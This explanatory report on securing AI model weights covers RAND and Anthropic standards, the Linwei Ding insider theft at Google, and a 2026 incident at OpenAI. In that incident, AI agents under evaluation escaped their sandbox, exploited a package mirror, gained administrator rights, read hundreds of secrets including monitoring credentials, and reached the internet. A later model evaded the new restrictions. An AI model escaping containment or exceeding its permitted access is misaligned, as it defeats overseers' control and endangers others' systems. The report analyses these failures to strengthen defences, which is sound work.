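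RAND's SL3 covers some insiders whom ASL-3 does not. One of RAND's examples of an insider is a senior member of the research team. A company could thus meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3.

Anthropic excludes the states and other well-resourced groups because it expects testing to confirm that the model wouldn't make them much more able to do harm. That is plausible for a government that already has weapons laboratories. But a thief can also sell or publish the weights, and then the terrorist groups that ASL-3 is supposed to stop would have them. The argument also depends on what the model can do, so Anthropic would have to make it again for every stronger model.

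The company gives no similar reason for excluding insiders. It says it is committed to improving these protections as it prepares for higher levels. Two-party authorisation already makes theft harder for a dishonest employee acting alone, though the standard doesn't promise to stop one. Anthropic deserves some credit for saying which attackers it hadn't prepared for, because this gives outsiders something specific to criticise, unlike a bare claim that the weights are "secure".

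### Fewer people and a second approval

Suppose each employee's account has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others. If *n* people have standing access to the weights, the chance that an intruder gets at least one of their accounts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If access requires two people from the group, the intruder needs at least two accounts, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.99ⁿ − *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹. The last term is the probability that exactly one account is compromised.

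| People with access | At least one account compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 60% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |

Requiring a second approval helps much more in a small group. With 200 people, it still leaves a 60% chance that two accounts are compromised within the year, a far greater risk than giving ten people access without any approval. The second column of percentages somewhat overstates the risk, because the intruder has to control both accounts at once and the company may discover the first compromise before the second occurs.

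The 0.4% for ten people assumes that the accounts fail independently, but they often won't, because all ten people probably use the same identity provider, help desk and type of laptop. If there is also a 1% yearly chance of an event that exposes all ten accounts together, such as a malicious software update, the figure rises to 1.4%.

An intruder can also use the first account to get the second approval. A request from a colleague's real account looks genuine, and a busy approver may not ask questions. If the approver consents half the time, the intruder's chance of success is about 5%, roughly twelve times the original figure. If approvers always consent, the chance returns to 10%, and the second approval adds only a record of who approved the request.

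A dishonest employee doesn't have to compromise the first account, because they already have valid access, as did the engineer who stole trade secrets from Google. Under two-party authorisation, such a person would still need an accomplice or an inattentive colleague.

Some of RAND's measures reduce this dependence. The day's wait at SL4 is meant to stop an intruder who controls several employees' devices from proposing and approving a change overnight. RAND also asks for separate layers of defence (two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5), each of which should hold even if all the others fail, and it wants testers to attack each layer separately. A company could apply the same idea to approvals by choosing approvers from another team and having them confirm unusual requests by phone. It must also make sure nobody can bypass the approval, for example by using features that let a user force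 a change through, which RAND specifically mentions.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Weights are unusually large for secrets. In 2024, RAND estimated that frontier models took up a terabyte or more and expected them to grow. A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so dividing that by the connection speed in bits per second gives the time a thief needs to copy it. The last column uses a tenth of the full size because RAND advises assuming that this might be enough.

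| Limit on outgoing data | One terabyte | One tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 5% of the weights a year, RAND's example for SL4 | 20 years | 2 years |

A thief could copy the model weights in one evening at 1 Gbit/s but would need days at 10 Mbit/s, which gives the security team time to notice and stop the theft before the copy is complete. An intruder who tries to go faster produces a burst of traffic that should set off an alarm.

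Intruders can go undetected for longer than nine days, though. Microsoft's went unnoticed for about six weeks, long enough to copy more than four terabytes at a steady 10 Mbit/s. A rate limit must therefore be combined with monitoring that can tell slow theft from normal traffic, or be as low as in RAND's SL4 example, where an intruder could copy only a twentieth of the file in a year of undetected access.

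Very low limits on outgoing data are difficult for a company with customers, because the answers it sends them also leave the data centre. A service that sends out a million tokens (fragments of words) each second, at about four bytes per token, needs about 32 Mbit/s for the text alone. A thief with that much capacity could remove a terabyte in about three days. Images and video need far more capacity. The developer can give each group of servers its own limit and check that outgoing data looks like answers to customers, but an intruder may be able to disguise the stolen data.

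The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about this measure, with some calling it extremely useful and compatible with normal work and others calling it ineffective and very disruptive. They may have disagreed partly because they were imagining different systems, since an internal research server can work with much less outgoing data than a public chatbot.

Anthropic found that setting limits had already improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions, because it had to find out where data was leaving its systems and why. It expects the limits will eventually be low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even after a serious compromise. It also sees the limits as preparation for keeping weights on disconnected networks, if that becomes necessary.

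A bandwidth limit protects only the network connections it covers, so it doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk or using a backup server that the security team forgot. It also doesn't protect small secrets, because a megabyte of training code takes less than a second to transfer at 10 Mbit/s.

### Legal requirements and outside checks

Most of these measures are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Under the code, signatories should state which attackers their security is supposed to stop. They should also restrict access to unreleased weights to the people and software that need it, with MFA and regular reviews.

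California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The law leaves the choice of security measures largely to the company, so a short, general description may be enough. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a published safety framework and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

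An Illinois law that takes effect on the same day as New York's addresses the security of model weights more directly. It requires large developers to adopt safeguards against theft of the weights, tampering and unauthorised access, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028.

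Leading AI developers don't publish their security levels, so outsiders have little information about them. Anthropic named its measures in 2025 but didn't say how many people could request the weights or how fast data could leave. In May 2025, Thiergart's personal assessment was that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few might have begun on parts of SL4.

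More recent ratings are also second-hand. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times story of 4 December in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, says only that they were below it. A company at level 3 can probably stop crime syndicates and insiders, but one below it may not be able to. At either rating, the companies could not count on keeping out a capable state.

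Auditors could make such ratings easier to check by publishing how many people have standing access to the weights, how many can approve a request, and how long it would take to send out a full copy with every exit running at its limit. They could also report whether a test attempt to get data out succeeded. RAND recommends such tests at SL4, including running software inside the protected environment that keeps trying to contact the internet.

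## The Linwei Ding case at Google: theft by an employee with valid access

For almost a year from May 2022, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets. He did not need to steal a login or move from one system to another, because Google had already given him access.

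### What he took and how Google found out

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded files from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Less than a month after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up was emailing him about becoming its chief technology officer. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. He did not tell Google about the start-up's approach or his own company.

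News reports give different totals because they count different things. The first indictment, in 2024, mentioned more than 500 files and the second more than 1,000. The government later put the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The government treated 105 of these documents as trade secrets. They covered Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its systems built from bought-in chips (GPUs), a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. The charges didn't concern model weights.

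On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google noticed, and an investigator questioned him within six days. Ding said he wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had permanently deleted every copy. He didn't mention the earlier files. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he downloaded the earlier files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he must have done this after signing the statement.

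Google discovered the main theft because it learned, around 29 December, that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive, not because its security systems had detected it. Google suspended his network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his past activity, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, the oldest of them 19 months old. Ding had changed the format of the material before uploading it, which helped him avoid immediate detection, but Google could still reconstruct what he had done from its logs.

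The jury also convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would do so. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out those convictions on 20 August 2026 for lack of evidence but left the seven for theft in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine, which Miller (2026) gives as $2,500 and Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives as $25,000.

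Ding's appeal was pending in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The US government also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him that month, as reported in Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That assessment helped Ding in court, but it should worry security teams because a more careful thief would presumably have been harder to find.

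### What each defence could do

Google required two-factor login for every employee's work account. The login process correctly verified Ding, who was using his own account. His office badge was easier to misuse. While he was in China in December 2023, a colleague scanned it at Ding's building in the US on three days, at his request. A badge is a bearer credential, so it works for whoever holds it.

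The false badge scans could have exposed Ding, because Google compares where an employee scans a badge with the network address of their login and alerts its security team if the locations differ. The Department of Justice doesn't say whether Ding's account set off such an alert.

Google identified and authenticated each device before it could join the corporate network, and Ding copied the files on a laptop Google had issued to him. The zero-trust access system that Google built after 2009 would have recognised both him and the laptop, so it had no basis for refusing him either. It could restrict his access only according to rules about what he was allowed to read.

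In the small access graph, Ding corresponds to the researcher who owns the laptop. He didn't follow a chain of arrows, so removing arrows further along wouldn't have affected him. The damage he could do depended on how much he could reach in one step.

### Whether Ding could read more than his job required

Least privilege could have helped only if Ding had access to documents he didn't need. The Department of Justice alleged that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them, and that Ding's duties entitled him to confidential information about the data centres' hardware, software and AI models. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports, however, that his lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents and that Google's confidentiality labels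 were incoherent.

Both accounts may be partly right, because "many" documents doesn't mean all of them. The lawyers had a reason to stress open access, since information is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it. The jury rejected their argument, but that doesn't show that Google practised least privilege, because a company might satisfy the law with guards, logins and confidentiality agreements and still let far too many people read a file.

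If the lawyers' figure is correct for even a few of the 105 documents, Google failed to apply least privilege to them. It's harder to say whether narrower access would have stopped Ding. His responsibilities included making GPUs run efficiently, while at least three of the seven categories of trade secrets concerned TPUs, including the chip's internal specifications. A GPU programmer might not need those, but Ding worked on a software platform that managed both kinds of chip, so he may have had good reasons to consult some of the TPU documents.

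The indictment and the trial coverage don't establish how many of the 105 documents Ding needed for his work, or who could open each one, so least privilege might have prevented most of the theft or hardly any of it.

### Controls on people who are allowed in

**Narrower project access** limits documents to the people on a project instead of opening them to the whole company. Ding would have had to ask for anything outside his work, and an engineer who asks for chip specifications from several unrelated projects is easier to notice than one who simply opens them. The drawback is that researchers wait for access requests to be answered and repeat work they can't see. A search tool that shows a document's title and owner but hides its contents would reduce the repeated work, though some titles are revealing.

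**Expiring grants** end access after a fixed time unless somebody renews them. A 90-day limit would have required about three renewals during Ding's year of uploads. His manager would probably have approved them for current work, so the limit would have helped only with documents from finished projects. If 1,000 researchers each held ten such grants and each renewal took ten minutes of staff time, renewals would take about 6,700 hours a year, the work of roughly four people. Interruptions may do more harm than the lost hours, particularly if a permission expires in the middle of a long training run.

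**Limits on bulk copying** work much better for model weights than for documents. A 10 Mbit/s limit would stretch the transfer of a terabyte of weights to nine days, but 14,000 pages at 100 kilobytes each come to 1.4 gigabytes, which would take about 19 minutes to send. Ding's uploads averaged about 25 documents a week over the year. A limit strict enough to catch that would also catch engineers who were simply reading a lot.

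Restricting where files can go is more promising. A company can forbid uploads from work laptops to personal accounts, though this inconveniences staff who also use those laptops for private business. Blocking uploads by address alone might not have been enough to stop Ding, because his personal account was on Google's own cloud service. The control would have had to distinguish between accounts on that service.

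Detection of unusual use compares what people do with what they or their colleagues normally do. False alarms take up investigators' time. If a detector flags one innocent person in 1,000 each week, a document collection open to 160,000 people produces 160 false alarms. If only 2,000 people can open the collection, there are two, and an investigator can look into both properly. Narrow access therefore makes monitoring more practical even when the thief is one of the people who still have access.

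Monitoring also burdens honest staff. Researchers often have legitimate reasons to read outside their field, and some will stop if security interviews them about it.

An alarm is useful only if it leads to a thorough response. Google questioned Ding by 8 December but did not suspend his access or find the earlier uploads until about three weeks later. Once it had confirmed the new upload, it could have searched his full history and suspended his access to sensitive documents in the meantime. Under a rule requiring this, some innocent employees would lose a few days of work, but the rule would apply only after a confirmed upload. A company could also require a second person to approve any copy of its most sensitive material before it leaves the company.

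### A later allegation at xAI

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily restricted his work at OpenAI, but the order didn't decide whether he had stolen anything. In Ding's case, a jury reached a verdict after hearing both sides, although he has appealed.

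If xAI's account is right, closer monitoring of departing employees could catch this kind of theft. Such monitoring would have come too late for most of Ding's theft, because he finished his main series of uploads nearly eight months before he resigned.

### The dispute over internal compartments

Some security specialists would go further and divide an AI company into tight compartments, so that even senior researchers know little about projects other than their own. Their best argument is that a company can't make a leaked secret confidential again. Compartments are also the only one of these controls that limits what people can take away in memory. Ding told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing technology, according to Bloomberg Government. He was probably exaggerating, but an engineer who has read the whole design knows more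 than one who has read only part of it.

Prosecutors said the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process". Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that his lawyers compared a document to one piece of a puzzle and said the value came from the billions of dollars Google had spent on infrastructure. This argument has some force for chip designs, which are of limited use without factories and data centres. It is much weaker for an improved training method that fits in a few lines of code, because a rival that already has a computing cluster could use it the same day.

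Opponents of compartments argue that research depends on people seeing each other's work. A training run can fail because of the data, the code or the chips, and finding the cause may take someone who understands all three. Thiergart's objection to government-style compartments was also about lost productivity.

The loss of internal scrutiny is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Colleagues who can read a project's results may spot a mistake or object to a risk that the project's own team has played down. If only that team can see a worrying test result, its managers can more easily ignore it. Compartments can also strain trust, especially if managers grant access by nationality instead of by role. After a case like Ding's, Chinese employees who have done nothing wrong could lose access to work they are qualified to do.

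Neither argument justifies letting 160,000 people open a chip specification, since most of them would never use it for research or scrutiny. The disagreement is about access within the research teams. A company could restrict designs and training methods to the staff of each project, but let named reviewers from outside the project, including safety staff, read them on machines that block copying. The reviewers would still remember what they read, and their accounts would be valuable to an intruder, so the group would have to be small.

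A company can also measure part of the burden on researchers by recording how long they wait for access and how often document owners refuse it. Long waits would support the complaint that compartments slow research. If owners approve nearly every request within minutes, the compartments cause little delay, but they may also keep few people out.

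## OpenAI's research clusters: the 2024 design, the 2026 intrusion and the redesign

Linwei Ding stole files that Google had allowed him to open. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing started with far less access than Ding had, but they left their intended environment and gained wide access inside OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI had published a security design for its research clusters in 2024. In August 2026, it published a technical report on the intrusion and the changes it was making.

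### The design OpenAI published in June 2024

OpenAI said the supercomputers on which it trains its most capable models ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and used Microsoft's Entra ID as their central identity service. Entra ID can require more proof of identity when a login looks risky and flag unusual logins.

Kubernetes managed the workloads. This software runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. A user tells it what to run, and it starts the program in a container on a machine with enough room. All instructions go through one central interface, so anyone with full rights to it controls every workload on the cluster.

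Kubernetes grants these rights through roles. A role is a list of permitted actions, such as starting jobs for one project or reading that project's stored passwords. An administrator gives the role to a person, a group or a service account. Kubernetes blocks any action that no role allows, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975. An account with five narrow roles can do everything that any of the five allows. The built-in cluster-admin role allows every action.

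A role determines whether a researcher may start a job, but the job itself can still have dangerous privileges, such as access to its host machine's files. OpenAI used admission policies, which Kubernetes applies before a workload starts, to limit containers' privileges and network access. Ordinary containers share their machine's operating system, so a flaw in that system can let a program escape its container. For some riskier tasks, OpenAI added a layer of isolation called gVisor.

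The network blocked outgoing traffic unless the destination was on an approved list. OpenAI kept this list short by using private links, which connect two systems inside the cloud without crossing the public internet. Weight storage was behind such a link. Changes to the infrastructure's code needed approval from several people, and an automatic process restored the approved settings, usually several times a day.

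### One researcher's request for weights

AccessManager is the service OpenAI built to manage its staff's permissions. Suppose a researcher needs an unreleased model's weights for two weeks of experiments. The two weeks are invented, because OpenAI doesn't publish its time limits, but the steps follow its description:

1. The researcher logs in through Entra ID.
2. The researcher searches AccessManager for the storage that holds the weights. GPT-4 suggests a role that gives access to it, preferably a specific one.
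3. AccessManager sends the request to the approvers named in the policy for that storage. More than one person has to agree.
4. The researcher receives the role with an expiry date.
5. The researcher starts a job. Kubernetes checks the researcher's role and then checks the job against the admission policies.
6. The job requests the weights over the private link. Azure authenticates the request and checks that it has permission.
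7. If the job tries to send the weights to an unapproved outside address, the network blocks it.
8. After two weeks, the role expires unless somebody renews it.

Expiry shortens the time a stolen account is useful. If the researcher needs the weights for two 14-day periods a year, the account has access on 28 days instead of 365. An intruder who takes over the account on a random day has about an 8% chance of finding the weights already accessible. However, a patient intruder can wait for the next grant, and expiry doesn't delete copies that a job has saved elsewhere.

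Step 6 may be the weakest point. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the job acts with the researcher's permission or a service account's. If the job uses a shared service account with standing access, it bypasses AccessManager, just as the cluster's shared account in the small access graph would bypass two-party authorisation.

### Indirect routes around a default-deny rule

Step 7 is only as effective as the list of approved destinations. Network rules usually apply to one connection at a time. If a job may contact a package mirror, and the mirror may contact the internet, neither connection breaks a rule, but together they may give the job a route to the internet.

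A private link can create the same problem. It keeps a service off the public internet, but it connects the workload to whatever that service can reach. In its technical report, OpenAI lists private links, shared services and cloud infrastructure among the possible routes around a network boundary. On 20 July it deleted the private links between its research workloads and a service that fetched web content for them.

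A company therefore has to check what each approved destination can contact, then what those systems can contact, and so on. A single service with open internet access can undo the restriction, even if the approved list contains only five internal services. If that service needs software from outside, a separate system can fetch it in advance, check it and deliver a fixed copy.

### Three access arrangements that failed

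The 2024 page and the 2026 report may describe different parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. The page covers training supercomputers on Azure, while the report covers an environment that gives models temporary computers to work on during training and testing. The report doesn't name the cloud provider, but one server in its timeline has an identifier in the format Amazon's cloud uses. The report also doesn't mention AccessManager, so the intrusion isn't evidence that AccessManager failed, though it suggests that OpenAI hadn't applied the same principles everywhere.

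**Many workloads shared one credential.** By design, they used it to install software from the package mirror, a product called Artifactory that OpenAI ran itself. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, points out that the mirror therefore couldn't tell the workloads apart, although each ran in its own container. OpenAI couldn't revoke one workload's access without affecting the others. When agents found a way to use the credential to gain administrator rights, every workload that held it could do the same.

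OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July. However, the rebuilt mirror still accepted some requests from callers that hadn't identified themselves, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Removing a shared credential doesn't make a service safer if callers can then use the service without any credential. Giving each workload its own short-lived credential, bound to that workload, would have let the mirror identify callers and limit what each one could do.

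**The package mirror needed internet access to download software, but many of the workloads were supposed to have none.** Direct blocking worked at least once. OpenAI reports that its outgoing network controls blocked an agent that had already taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. The agent later got out through the mirror.

**Administrator rights on one cluster led to other systems.** On 19 July, agents gained cluster-admin rights on one cluster. During the same run, they gained tokens for the service that stored secrets, the cloud's identity system and the build system. They read 956 secrets, including the mirror's master keys and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder with the sensor credentials may be able to interfere with what defenders can see of the intrusion, though OpenAI doesn't report that this happened.

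The small access graph shows why these arrangements matter. Its evaluation sandbox has no outgoing arrows, so an intruder who starts there can reach no other part. If the intruder can take control of the package mirror from the sandbox, they can reach three parts, namely the mirror, the cluster and the weights. If control of the cluster also gives them the build system's tokens, they can reach five, which is everything except the laptop and the repository.

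The two changes that had limited the laptop thief to three parts don't stop this intruder from reaching the weights through the build system and a model server. The new arrow between the cluster and the build system also lets the laptop thief reach all seven other parts again. The graph is invented, and OpenAI doesn't report that the agents reached any weights through such a route.

### Software flaws, excess privilege and weak segmentation

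Between 26 June and 13 July, agents exploited at least three flaws in Artifactory that were new to both OpenAI and JFrog, the company that makes it, so OpenAI couldn't have installed fixes in advance. Removing functions it didn't use might have avoided some of the flaws, but there was no way to know which ones.

Another flaw, in the version of Linux on a machine underneath the mirror, was already public. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) describes it as recently disclosed. Faster patching could have closed it, but OpenAI doesn't say how long the fix had been available, so it's hard to judge whether its staff were slow.

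Excess privilege is a different problem, because software can work as intended and still allow too much. The shared credential and the tokens for other systems are examples. If the tokens the agents could reach had opened only the secrets needed for one job, taking them would have exposed far fewer than 956 secrets. OpenAI isn't entirely clear about the order of events. Its narrative describes the tokens alongside the cluster-admin rights, but its timeline puts the reading of the secrets more than an hour before the agents took control of the machine the mirror ran on, so some of the access may not have depended on controlling the whole cluster.

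Segmentation failed because the mirror connected workloads, the internet and the cluster's machines. If the mirror had held only a fixed set of packages and had no internet access, an intruder could still have used a new flaw to take control of it, but couldn't have used it to reach the internet. Running the mirror in a separate cluster without any valuable credentials would also have protected the other systems.

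Agents also found signing keys that earlier activity had left in parts of the mirror readable without a login. Deleting an intruder's accounts isn't enough while such keys remain. The keys probably stayed there because nobody had noticed a later compromise. Horatau instead blames the clean-up after the first compromise, but OpenAI dates the theft of a signing key to 13 July, a week after that clean-up.

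### What OpenAI detected and when

OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity before 19 July.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw internet access that the rules didn't allow | OpenAI did not yet understand the wider implications |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to an evaluation and let the evaluation continue |
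| 5 July | The mirror had stopped working, and responders found that someone had gained administrator rights over it | OpenAI took it offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual requests linked to the mirror's identities | Responders stopped the active evaluation runs and began a wider investigation |

The June alert is the most troubling. Agents had gained administrator rights over the mirror the day before, and the responders correctly identified the evaluation responsible and saw that it was using the mirror to move through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the compromised mirror offline only eight days later, after the outage.

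The evaluation tested hacking ability, so the on-call staff may have taken suspicious traffic as a sign that the test was working as intended. But a hacking test should have a list of permitted targets, and activity against anything else is a reason to stop the test, whatever the explanation. A written rule to that effect would have spared the staff from deciding whether the traffic was harmless.

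OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The repairs had closed the known routes, and three early attempts to get out through the rebuilt mirror failed. But the mirror was still the same kind of service in the same position, and a new flaw was enough to give agents internet access again early the next day.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, early enough for responders to protect the stored secrets, which the agents read at 14:43. But responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

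### The damage OpenAI reported

OpenAI found no effect on customer data or on the functioning or availability of its products. Agents had replaced a trusted software package in the mirror with their own version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it. The agents also created public entry points that might have exposed a limited part of the research environment to the internet. The worst known consequences were outside the company, at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

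OpenAI rebuilt the compromised cluster along with its database and storage. It locked down the weights of the main models involved, moved them to restricted storage and began replacing their encryption keys. The technical report describes no theft of weights, but it doesn't state whether any of the 956 secrets could have opened weight storage, so outside readers can't tell how close the agents came to the weights.

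The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but more independent evidence would be useful because OpenAI was both the victim and the company responsible. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who called OpenAI's July disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Sabin reports that in August the attorney general of Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI and officials from other states asked it to preserve documents.

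### The August redesign

The redesign assumes that an intruder may take over any individual workload, service or machine. The table lists the main changes and the failures they address.

| Failure | Change |
|---|---|
| Workloads reached the internet indirectly | Two independent layers of network isolation |
| Agents created new public entry points | Controls that stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries |
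| A flaw in a shared operating system opened a machine to agents | Virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted code |
| The mirror connected systems that should have been separate | Shared services isolated, restricted or replaced |
| Credentials opened too many systems | Fewer standing privileges |
| Staff let a suspicious evaluation continue | Clearer rules on when to raise an alarm and who may stop a run |

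Each sandbox has its own layer of network isolation, and the cluster's infrastructure provides a second. An intruder who disables the sandbox's restrictions is still bound by the cluster's. But if both layers allow traffic to the same vulnerable service, neither will stop the intruder. The two layers would not have been enough in July without the change to shared services. OpenAI removed the package mirror from this environment.

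A virtual machine has its own operating system, so an intruder who exploits a flaw in that system still has to break the software that separates virtual machines from each other before reaching the physical machine. This isolation is stronger than an ordinary container's, but it usually takes more computing power.

Preventing workloads from changing their own boundaries keeps the other controls in place. The agents had used cloud credentials to create public entry points, which no sandbox setting would have prevented. The permission to change network rules, like the rules of Google's policy engine, has to be kept where neither the workloads nor their supporting services can reach it.

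OpenAI gives the least detail about its changes to privileges, although excessive privileges probably did most to expose the 956 secrets. On 18 August it wrote that it had reduced standing privileges, but it didn't say how many secrets a cluster could still read or which workloads still shared credentials. The technical report's list of changes mostly covers networks, sandboxes and monitoring.

OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts from its new monitoring system to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the staff could let the run continue without proving it was safe. If the rule had applied to the alert on 19 July, the runs would have stopped by about 12:35, two hours before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI hasn't made clear whether the rule covers alerts from other monitoring tools.

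### Why layers must also be clean

Two layers help far less if an intruder can attack them one at a time. Suppose a company does 1,000 test runs, and in each run the agents have a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking any given layer. With one layer, the chance that agents get out in at least one run is about 63%. If they have to break two independent layers in the same run, the chance is about 0.1%.

If a layer stays broken after the run that broke it, later runs need to break only the other one. Each layer has a 63% chance of failing at some point in the 1,000 runs, so the chance that both do is about 40%. These probabilities are invented, but the effects of a failure also carried over between runs in the July intrusion, where a later run could use signing keys that earlier activity had left behind. A company should therefore delete everything in a sandbox after each run and replace any credentials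 the sandbox could have exposed. It should do the same for shared services, because cleaning the sandbox doesn't remove what an intruder left in the mirror.

The changes disrupted OpenAI's work. The company paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks, and a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to the new environment in mid-August. Its largest planned training run of that type was also on hold. Disruption like this leads companies to grant exceptions, so OpenAI will need to check regularly for permissions that somebody restored to finish urgent work.

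### A lapse after the redesign

On 20 September, a model in training got around the new restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, attributes this to a gap in the filter on name lookups, which translate website names into network addresses. Like the package mirror, the lookup service was a supporting service that offered an indirect way out.

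Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person responded about three minutes later. The automatic stop didn't work as expected, and the run continued for roughly another two and a half hours until staff ended it by hand. OpenAI suspended the relevant training and evaluation of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October.

*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI would go beyond restricting internet access and stop letting its frontier models go online during training. The models practise on stored copies of web pages instead. The infrastructure still needs some outside connections so that staff can run and monitor experiments, and OpenAI has to prevent models from using those connections.

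The company also had its own models attack the new environment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. These findings are a reason not to treat the August design as finished.

By November, OpenAI could stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That addresses the slow shutdown in September, but it would not have helped on 27 June, when nobody gave the order.

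### Ordinary design errors or a new class of attacker

Horatau argues that the intrusion was mainly a failure of ordinary security engineering. Security engineers have dealt with sandbox escapes for more than 30 years, and designers of modern browsers assume that an attacker will eventually escape the sandbox. OpenAI put agents trained to find flaws next to a shared service with internet access, and many of the agents used the same credential. Horatau therefore attributes much of the agents' apparently exceptional ability to the weakness of the environment.

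OpenAI's own statements partly support this. Its October 2026 policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, describes insecure software and weak access controls as problems that have persisted for decades. A reviewer could have spotted the shared credential and the mirror's internet connection on a diagram, without knowing about any of the new flaws.

The case for a new class of attacker starts with those flaws. Finding at least three in one product in less than three weeks would be impressive for a human team. OpenAI had tested the sandbox before the intrusion, and its first disclosure called the environment "highly isolated" and the incident "unprecedented" (OpenAI, 2026). In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that another of its models could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

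Outside experts quoted by Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, said that standard network restrictions may no longer be enough for models with the strongest hacking abilities, and that tests may need a completely separate environment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

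Design errors explain how far the agents got inside OpenAI better than the agents' ability does. Previously unknown flaws gave them control of the mirror, but that control was so valuable because of the mirror's position and the credentials within reach. The agents' ability better explains why the errors mattered so quickly. A poorly placed service might survive for years if attackers rarely find new flaws in it, but it becomes much more dangerous when they can make thousands of automated attempts to find them.

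The later evidence doesn't settle the dispute. The September lapse came from an ordinary mistake, a gap in a filter, but the October tests showed that models could also get past stronger barriers. It would help if OpenAI rebuilt the old environment without any real credentials and gave experienced human testers several weeks and the same starting access as the agents. If the testers also reached cluster-admin, the design would deserve most of the blame. If they got stuck at the mirror while the agents repeatedly broke through, the case for a new class of attacker would be much stronger.

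## Hugging Face in July 2026: how stored credentials spread one intrusion

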